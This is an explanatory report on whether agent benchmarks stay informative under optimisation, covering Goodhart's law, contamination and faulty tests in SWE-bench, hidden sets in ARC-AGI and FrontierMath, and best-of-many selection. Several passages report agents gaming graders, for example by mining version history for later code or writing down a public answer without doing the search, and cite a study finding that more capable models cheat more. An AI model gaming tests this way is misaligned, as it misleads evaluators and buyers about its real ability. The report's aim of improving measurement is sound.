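# Can agent benchmarks resist optimisation against them, and should they?

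## What it means to optimise against a benchmark

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system carries out over many steps with tools, together with a rule for scoring the result. The tasks may be bugs to repair, servers to configure or buildings to design. Companies advertise their models with these scores, and researchers treat them as evidence of a *target capability*, the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A great deal of effort goes into raising the scores. *Optimisation pressure* is the sum of that effort, whether it comes from a developer training a model or from the model itself during a task. The effort can raise a score by making the system more capable or by finding a *shortcut*, a way to raise the score that does not require the target capability.

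To keep a score informative under this pressure, benchmark designers can use hidden tests, limits on feedback, regular replacement of tasks, random choice of tasks and protected scoring. Each method acts at a particular step between task and score, so the report describes those steps first.

### From instruction to score

In a small coding task adapted from an illustration in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a web application lets in any visitor who leaves the password field empty. The *instruction* briefly describes the fault and the repair wanted. The *environment* is a sealed-off computer that holds the application's source code and the programs needed to run it. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to this environment. It sends the model the instruction, then runs each command the model writes (to open a file, change a line or run the tests, for example)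 and returns the output, until the model stops or the time runs out.

The harness then passes the changed code to the *grader*. In Anthropic's example, the grader has two tests, which check that the application rejects an empty password and a null password (no value at all). The grader can also include a program that scans the code for known weaknesses, a check that the security log recorded a blocked attempt, and a second language model that marks the quality of the code against a written rubric. A model rarely does the same thing twice, so evaluators run each task several times. The *score* is usually the average over attempts and tasks. A familiar example is the percentage of tasks solved, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used in *SWE-bench* for bugs from real software projects.

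The processor, memory and time allowed are also part of the task, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, which is a benchmark of command-line tasks. With the usual time limit, two harnesses running the same model, GPT 5.4, scored 20 percentage points apart. The gap closed with a longer limit, so much of the better harness's advantage was speed. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, found a much smaller difference between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% in seven of them, possibly because every run had six hours. A score therefore belongs to a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, and a developer can work on any of the three.

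### Who adapts, and to what

Developers and agents optimise against a benchmark in three ways. Some developers train the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned credit. Others only select the version, prompt or harness that scored best. The agent itself adapts during a run, by reading an error message and trying again, or by searching the environment for something that will get its work past the tests.

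Selecting whichever version of an agent scores best can fit it closely to a test, even without training the model. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, left the underlying model unchanged and let an automatic search method called GEPA rewrite an agent's prompt, keeping the rewrites that did better on a fixed set of hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that mixed the old tasks with new ones, the tuned agent scored 54.5% and the untuned agent 56.8%. These percentages fit 24 runs on the original set and 44 on the larger one, which would make the gain two runs and the shortfall one, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The prompt is better evidence, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103, and the new text consisted of lessons filed under the names of individual tasks.

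GEPA had adapted to the *items*, the particular tasks in the set. An agent or developer can also adapt to the *kind of task* or to the *grader*. In the login example, a model that has seen the repaired file in its training data can reproduce it, which is adaptation to the item. A model that has practised on hundreds of other login faults has adapted to the kind of task. A model that has adapted to the grader has learned what such graders check, and may write code that rejects empty and null passwords but lets in a visitor who types a single space.

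Existing terms do not quite match these distinctions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test items and "benchmaxxing" for any other optimisation toward a benchmark, whether by inventing similar exercises or by guessing what a grader rewards. "Benchmaxxing" therefore covers two different things, because practising on similar exercises may well make a system better at the work, while studying the grader does not necessarily do so.

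The same paper repeats an experiment that helps distinguish learning a benchmark's specific tasks from mastering that kind of task. The experiment takes 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark and makes small changes to their requirements or starting code, with matching changes to the tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. An agent that had mastered this kind of task should have lost less. However, the altered tasks may be a little harder, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop is due to that.

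An agent can become adapted to a grader without anyone intending to cheat, because graders have quirks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the tests required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but the instruction didn't mention this. An agent that happened to know the rule would pass where an equally able agent might fail. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and in 57% of those 28 the instruction and the tests similarly disagreed. Anyone who learns what the tests check, rather than how to do the work, can gain a point or two from each mismatch.

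### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is of little use to benchmark designers because it leaves out how the measure fails and how badly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms of failure. In their general setting, a "regulator" has a goal it cannot observe directly, so it acts on a metric instead. For a benchmark, the goal is the target capability and the metric is the score.

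*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of picking winners by an imperfect measure. A developer who tests fifty versions of an agent and keeps the top scorer has selected for both ability and luck, so the winner's score probably overstates its ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable whenever the metric is inexact.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a metric works over the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Some tasks in PLE call for the cheapest design that meets the building code. Among ordinary sound designs, low cost is a sign of good engineering, but below some cost a design has to leave out something the building needs. Han and colleagues therefore award no credit for low cost unless the design meets every safety and feasibility requirement.

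*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening on something that moves the metric without moving the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Marks on two different tests may both go up, and the marks on one become a poorer guide to the marks on the other. The equivalent for agents is a developer who trains a model to produce its answers in the file layout that several benchmarks share. (The pupils are none the worse for it, and neither is the model. It is the inference from the score that suffers.)

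*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with a goal of its own. The usual example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. In benchmarks, the second party may be a developer who wants a place on the leaderboard, or an agent shaped by training to earn credit. The US standards agency NIST mentions a case from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, in which agents searched a project's version history and found information about later versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

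The variant depends partly on whose perspective one takes. The developer sees training on file layouts as a causal mistake, because it raises the score without improving the ability being measured, while the benchmark's author sees it as the act of another party with other aims. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An evaluator can correct for luck with arithmetic, but cannot tell from the scores alone that an agent has read the answer.

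### What a score of 4 is worth

Suppose that each system's score is its ability plus an error due to luck, and that across systems the two are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a system scores 4, how able is it likely to be?

The expected ability is 2. Ability and error have the same distribution, so nothing favours one over the other as the source of the 4, and on average each contributes half. The general formula, which appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimisation against learned models of human preference, is

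$$E[A \mid S=s] = \mu_A + (s-\mu_A-\mu_E)\,\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $A$ is ability, $E$ (in the subscripts) is error, $S$ is the score, $\mu$ stands for a mean and $\sigma^2$ for a variance. With both means 0 and both variances 1, this gives 4 × ½ = 2. If the benchmark were more precise, with an error variance of ¼, the same score would imply an ability of 3.2.

Building a few hundred such versions and keeping the best would give a score of about 4. On a second benchmark of the same ability, with a fresh and independent error, that winner would score 2 on average, which would look like a collapse even though the system had not changed. Selection by score still works, but wastefully. A system that scores 6 has an expected ability of 3, and each further point of score adds half a point of expected ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents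 that are part of the world they act in, calls this the variant that seems easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics already provides the correction.

The correction assumes that the evaluator knows the error's distribution. If a developer trains on the test items and this adds 3 points to the error, the expected ability becomes (4 − 3) × ½ = 0.5. An evaluator who doesn't know about the training will still calculate 2.

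The formula also assumes normal errors, which is a bigger problem. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true quality at first rose with the proxy score and then fell, which cannot happen under the formula. Either the noise was not normal or another variant of Goodhart's law was at work. The shape of the noise can be enough to cause such a fall. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the likely reason is that one of them is enormous, not that both are fairly large.

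When ability and error are both normally distributed, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to combine an ability of 2 with an error of 2 as an ability of 0 with an error of 4, because two moderately rare values are more likely together than one very rare value. The result changes if ability stays normal but the error follows the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve with half its values between −1 and 1. An error above 20 then occurs about once in 63 draws, while an ability above 6 occurs about once in a billion, so a score of 20 is far more likely to come from a large error than from great ability.

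| Score | Expected ability, normal error | Expected ability, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

In the right-hand column, a better score is, past a certain point, a sign of a less able system. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the general result: if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as selection grows stronger, the expected true value of what is selected falls back to the average, which is no better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top values when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

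Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but a rare error can still be large enough to produce a top score by itself. Suppose one agent in a hundred has found a trick that earns full marks, and one in a thousand can earn them honestly. About ten in eleven perfect scores then come from the trick, even if mid-range scores are good evidence of ability.

Tricks of that size exist. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the agent had to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known network was public, and the agent wrote it down, with no sign of a search, and received full credit. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without a shortcut, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is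 full credit. They looked for such cases deliberately, so these figures do not give the distribution of errors across all runs, but they do show that a single score can be wrong by the full length of the scale.

All these calculations rely on a weak assumption, independence. In a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objects that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, not because of random noise. The essay concedes that independence does not hold in practice. There is also evidence against it for agents. NIST cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass and found that more capable models generally cheated more. If so, a suspiciously high score is evidence of an ability to find loopholes, which benchmarks are seldom meant to measure.

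### Two meanings of "resist"

The claim that a benchmark resists optimisation may mean that its score is hard to raise, or that its score keeps tracking the target capability as people raise it. A benchmark can have either property without the other.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on it. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness nobody could reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The original score had been hard to raise because the measurement was faulty. Anyone can make a benchmark's scores hard to raise by including impossible tasks. Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task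 first when a capable model fails it in every one of many attempts.

In the other direction, a score can climb quickly and remain good evidence. With normal errors the developer in the example above drives the score from 4 to 6 and gets a real gain in ability of 1. A benchmark that developers use to improve their systems ought to allow this, and its scores should go up as the systems get better. (When working to the criteria amounts to such improvement is a question of its own.)

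For measurement, then, what matters is that the score tracks ability. People use scores to judge which agent to buy, whether a new version is better than the old one, or whether a system has reached some dangerous level of skill. They can't use a low, immovable score for any of these purposes if able and unable systems both get it. A benchmark therefore resists optimisation as long as expected ability keeps rising with the score under the pressure that developers and agents actually apply. In the table, the left-hand column meets this standard, even though every gain in score is twice the gain in ability, while the right-hand column fails it from a score of about 2.

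Under Shao and colleagues' stricter condition, the target capability must remain necessary for success. This is right for a single task but too strict for a whole benchmark. One leaky task in a hundred does little harm to a comparison between agents that are 20 points apart, though it matters a good deal when they are one point apart. The agent's intentions are irrelevant, because a shortcut spoils the inference whether or not the agent meant to cheat. For purposes of measurement, NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something unwanted.

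Whether a benchmark's scores track ability depends on how hard developers optimise against it, as well as on the benchmark itself. The same tasks and grader may rank agents correctly while developers ignore them, then stop doing so a year later, after everyone has trained on them, even if the code is unchanged. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone when this has happened. They need evidence from tasks that nobody has optimised for, such as the new tasks Wang and colleagues added after the tuning was done.

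## Published and hidden test items

When developers can read a benchmark's tasks, the answers tend to end up in training data. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented example. OpenAI released this set of 500 bug-repair tasks in August 2024, after three expert engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates from the original SWE-bench. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had tests that rejected correct repairs, and the models had seen some of the answers in training.

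### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked the problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required an implementation detail that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that nobody had asked for. A further 5.1% had other faults.

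One narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The test imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a repair that gives the same function another name fails. A wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original programmers fixed three faults in a single change, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

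The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no honest repair can pass any of them, the highest honest score is 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that. The audit would also have missed most tasks whose tests are too lenient. Such tests accept poor repairs, so o3 would usually have passed these tasks, which would have kept them out of the sample.

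OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models, for instance when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that such a parameter had appeared around Django 4.1, and its fix took this into account.

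To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received a task's identifier, description, tests and reference fix, which is the repair the human programmers originally made. It then had 15 turns to extract what another model had memorised about the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model produced. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't included the answer in its questions. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, produced the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

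These transcripts are good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI published examples without a rate, so they don't show how much exposure raised scores. The 31 "impossible" tasks give a better idea of the size of the effect, since they make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the gain of the preceding six months. Earlier models may have passed some of these tasks too, so the whole gain shouldn't be attributed to memory. OpenAI's conclusion that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure is plausible, but the company hasn't measured it.

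### Why a faulty test rewards memory

Memorising a published repair doesn't help a model that could have fixed the bug anyway. But passing a test like Pylint's, or meeting the unstated rule in the Terminal-Bench database task, takes either prior information about the requirement or a correct guess.

Suppose two models can both solve all 418 problems in SWE-bench Verified other than the 82 faulty ones. One has memorised nothing from the benchmark and scores 83.6%. The other has memorised enough to pass the tests on 31 of the faulty problems and scores 89.8%. A buyer would think the second model was clearly better, although the two are equally able.

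The faulty problems hardly mattered while models were weak, because models differed much more on the sound ones. Once every leading model can solve nearly all the sound problems, most of the remaining differences in score come from the faulty ones. The benchmark therefore measures ability less well as models improve, even if they have memorised no more of it.

### What 80.3% means on SWE-bench Pro

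In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and come from public and private codebases. The same interrogation method had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete reference fix. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

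An automatic filter first screened the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to each task's code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number may be higher. The reviewers found tests that were too strict or checked too little, and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements.

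The model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or 587 tasks. The engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark to be broken, which leaves only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Many of these passes can be explained by tests that accept an incomplete repair, since a task with such tests also counts as broken. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks despite some other main fault, whether by guessing well, by following the project's conventions or from memory.

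The score is therefore compatible with a wide range of ability. The model passed 70% of the sound tasks if it passed every broken one, and all of the sound tasks if it passed only 105 broken ones. Two agents that both score 80% could be anywhere in that range.

The eight-month rise is more informative than the final score. It amounts to about 417 tasks, of which at most 249 can be broken, so the pass rate on the sound tasks must have risen by at least 35 percentage points. Faulty tests cannot explain that improvement, though contamination might explain some of it.

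Broken tasks and contamination need different remedies. A test that is too strict lowers the scores of able models, and one that is too lenient raises the scores of weak models, even if nobody has seen the task before. Contamination raises the scores only of models that have seen the task, and it can do so even when the tests are perfect. Correcting a task's tests does not remove the advantage of models that have already seen it. Keeping the task secret leaves any flaws in its tests unfixed and may make them harder to find.

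Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include audit results, the unstated requirements that tests assume, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, the second score would replace the range of 70% to 100% with a single number.

### What to hold back

A benchmark's owner cannot keep a task secret if it came from public code. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent during a run, but both the tests and the reference fix are in the project's public history, where anyone collecting training data can find them. Secret tasks need new or private material. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) takes its ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other firms. The best configuration, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, solved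 38.8%. That is less than half the top score on SWE-bench Pro, but the difference is weak evidence of contamination because there are only ten tasks and nobody has matched them for difficulty with the public ones.

How different the hidden tasks should be from the published ones depends on the claim the score has to support. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that agent benchmarks are small, often a few hundred tasks, and that a developer can write knowledge of the tasks directly into an agent. In principle, a table of stored answers could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The paper distinguishes four levels of generality and argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden material should differ from the public material. It then checks 17 benchmarks against this principle.

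| What the agent should be able to do | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, under fixed conditions | US grade-school maths problems | More problems of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Booking a flight after the website has changed its layout | Problems that differ in the ways one would expect in use | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whatever a person might do on the web | Entire tasks | 1 of 8 |
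| Tasks in any domain | Both web browsing and robotics | Entire domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for plans to add a hidden set. Seven had neither a hidden set nor a plan for one. The survey dates from July 2024, and newer benchmarks may do better.

Their main example is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next. Its developers had written routines for the specific tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes its addresses, and it is no use on a different site. Kapoor and colleagues say that STeP's design suited its developers' purpose of combining fixed procedures for known tasks. The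 score would still mislead someone choosing an agent for general work on the web. A hidden set of extra tasks on the same six sites would probably not have helped much, since many of the routines would have worked there too. The hidden tasks would have needed to use other sites to expose the problem.

The same difficulty arises more subtly when a model trains on imitations of the test. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are grids of coloured squares, and the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The official scores came from hidden puzzles broadly similar to the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can exploit that similarity without seeing the hidden puzzles. A model invents new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions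 of rounds, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised on.

The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Its reasoning nevertheless included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Gemini had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material, but the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, available since 2019, could explain the colours without any training on invented puzzles.

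In ARC-AGI-3 the puzzles became small games, which the agent plays without being told the rules or the goal. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. It also hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and tried them on the full public set. With one harness, built at Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three the researchers had targeted, so the example seems to show that gains carry over unpredictably. The foundation concludes instead that such gains do not carry over to unseen games.

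### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone may use, 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones. Under its testing policy, the ARC Prize foundation reserves the semi-private set for testing commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the tasks there over the internet. It requires each developer to agree not to retain the data and keeps web search switched off, but it accepts that some of the material may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which is used for the ARC Prize competition. The foundation also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year so that an exposed set does not stay in use for long.

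To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. It accepts a new submission only if the two scores are within 10 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. It also treats a narrowing of the gap over time as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have become known.

This works if the public tasks are easier, so that the public score is normally higher and a leak lifts the semi-private score towards it. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder according to the current policy, although the foundation's April report had described them as easier. A leak would then raise a semi-private score that is already higher, widening the gap. Even without a leak, the gap disappears when a model gets nearly everything right.

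Even an ordinary gap between public and hidden scores can be hard to interpret. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The hidden puzzles may have been less familiar. The arrangement under which OpenAI retained no data, a precaution against leaks, also disabled the model's ability to call tools and may have lowered the score. OpenAI's service was also unstable during the official run. Land cannot separate these causes.

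Hiding the tasks doesn't settle how to run the test, either. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same semi-private games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and compressing long conversations. In March the leading models had all scored below 1% on this set. Memory of published games can't explain the rise, since these games were never published. Practice on similar games might explain part of it, and keeping the test games secret doesn't rule that out.

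### What secrecy costs

Logging is a more serious risk for agents than for models that answer single questions. Because the harness passes the model everything the agent reads, the developer's computers may have received most of the task by the end of a run. The grader's tests can stay with the evaluator, but a company that has the task can usually work out a good answer. A contract may forbid the company from keeping the data, but the evaluator generally can't check whether it complies.

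Secrecy also restricts outside research. *Schema* (2026) and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) both test methods for playing ARC-AGI-3. The foundation does not release most of the games for general academic use, so both papers had to use the 25 public ones, which the foundation considers unfit for measuring progress. Some agents in the second paper scored close to the maximum. The paper treats this as saturation of the public set only, and it cannot rule out contamination, since two of its models were released after the games.

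Outsiders also cannot check hidden problems for errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which a model can run code before it submits an answer. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it and keeps nearly all of the problems private. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the original estimate was that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 12 are public.

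Publication would not necessarily have exposed the errors sooner. FrontierMath's corrections came about 19 months after its announcement, and OpenAI's audit of the fully public SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after its release. In both cases, an organisation closely involved with the benchmark did the work. But publishing the items allows others to do this work and anyone to check the result.

FrontierMath also shows how an owner's interests can complicate secrecy. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It has all the statements and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. Epoch describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI will not train models on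 the material in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

The set of 50 gives less protection than it seems to. Epoch has hidden the answers, but OpenAI has the problem statements. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one, so a large company could easily pay for the answers. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Such a high score is not surprising, because the same model has contributed to solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nothing in these arrangements suggests that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders have to take its word that it didn't, which is awkward when the company being tested owns much of the test. Comparing the model's scores on problems OpenAI holds with its scores on problems OpenAI has never seen would be more convincing than the verbal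 agreement.

### Private content and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, aiming to get the benefits of secrecy without losing the public's trust. The *content* is the test material, including the questions, the answer key, the rule for comparing an output with the key and the formula for combining the results. The *design* specifies the ability that the benchmark measures and gives evidence that the scores do measure it.

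Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American university admissions test, as their example to follow. The College Board, which runs the test, keeps the questions confidential and supervises the candidates. It also publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, and outside specialists review the test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the questions confidential depends partly on the candidates. A pupil forgets most of the questions, while a company's server can record all of them exactly.

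In NIST's face recognition tests, vendors submit their algorithms and the agency runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation. It publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Truong and colleagues attribute the success of these tests to the secret images, the public reporting and NIST's neutrality. It seems at least as important that NIST runs the algorithms itself, so the images never have to leave the agency. Developers of commercial models seldom hand over their models, so an evaluator who copies NIST's secrecy usually still has to send out the questions, and ends up with something like ARC Prize's semi-private set.

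SEAL, a group of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI, uses private questions written by experts and excludes models that may have been exposed to them. But Scale also supplies training data to AI developers. That data could resemble the test, even unintentionally, and outsiders cannot compare the two. HELM, from Stanford University, instead publishes almost everything, including prompts and outputs, so anyone can check its scores but also train on its questions.

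On Chatbot Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The site uses these votes to rank the models with the Elo system from chess. New prompts keep arriving, so developers cannot memorise them in advance. But Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest result. Truong and colleagues consider the well-known ranking formula a weakness and say the rules for aggregating and reporting results should also be private. The Meta case does not support keeping either set of rules secret, because picking the best of 27 versions works just as well when the formula is secret. A public rule requiring developers to report every version they test would have dealt with the problem directly.

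The proposal is also somewhat unclear about whether scoring should be public or private. Truong and colleagues list the scoring rule and the formula as private content, yet they also want scoring methods to be publicly documented. This matters for agent benchmarks because the worst faults in SWE-bench were in the grader. If the tests are completely private, only the owner can discover that one of them requires the name `get_annotation`, but developers can write code to fit tests that are completely public.

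A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring formula and the kinds of checks the grader makes, keep the particular tests secret, and let independent reviewers inspect them. ARC-AGI-3 goes part of the way. Its formula compares the number of moves an agent needs with the number people need, and both the formula and the testing software are public. An agent can't learn from them how to play a game it has never seen. Outside academics review the foundation's policy, though they don't check every result. A benchmark's owner can also provide much of the audit trail that Ganhotra asks for without revealing any task, for example by publishing the proportion of tasks that reviewers found faulty and a second score on the sound ones. It is better to deal with unstated requirements by adding them to the instructions.

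Public design can also help evaluators judge candidates more accurately. Most of the economic models that Truong and colleagues review favour some secrecy or randomness to discourage gaming, but one line of work describes a "price of opacity", in which a hidden rule can sort candidates less accurately than a known one, particularly if the evaluator doesn't know what the candidates believe about it. For example, if a developer wrongly assumes that a hidden coding test ignores security, its agent may do badly because it wasn't prepared, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it lacks ability. Publishing what the test covers makes this mistake less likely.

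Truong and colleagues present their five cases as illustrations and rate them for privacy, openness and trust using their own judgement. They did not measure whether scores stay accurate for longer under the arrangement they recommend, and none of their cases is an agent benchmark. FrontierMath is a partial test of the idea, because Epoch publishes the benchmark's aims and methods but keeps most of the problems private. Even so, two fifths of the problems contained errors. Outsiders can judge from a public design whether a benchmark is meant to measure the right ability, but somebody independent still has to see the private tasks to check whether they work.

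Truong and colleagues themselves say hiding the content once is not enough. Its owner also has to limit access and add new tasks, because every evaluation exposes the old ones a little more, and developers can learn something about them even from the scores.

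## What a hidden test set gives away when it is used repeatedly

Any result reported from a hidden test depends on the hidden items, so it can reveal something about them. A score on 1,000 yes-or-no items takes one of 1,001 values, so it can carry up to about ten bits of information about the answers. A single score does little damage, but a developer who gets a score after every change and keeps the changes that seem to help gradually fits the agent to those items without reading any of them. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse of the test set, because each submission depends on the results of earlier ones.

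### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can inflate its score by testing many versions on the hidden set and announcing the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each would pass 50% of all the tasks from which the evaluator drew the test. On 100 hidden tasks, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would score about 59%, 9 points above its true pass rate. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points and the best score would be about 4 points too high.

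| Versions tested | Average excess of the best, 100 tasks | Average excess of the best, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 5.6 points |

Adding tasks reduces the excess more than limiting versions does. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the excess, while cutting the number of versions from 100 to 20 removes only a quarter of it.

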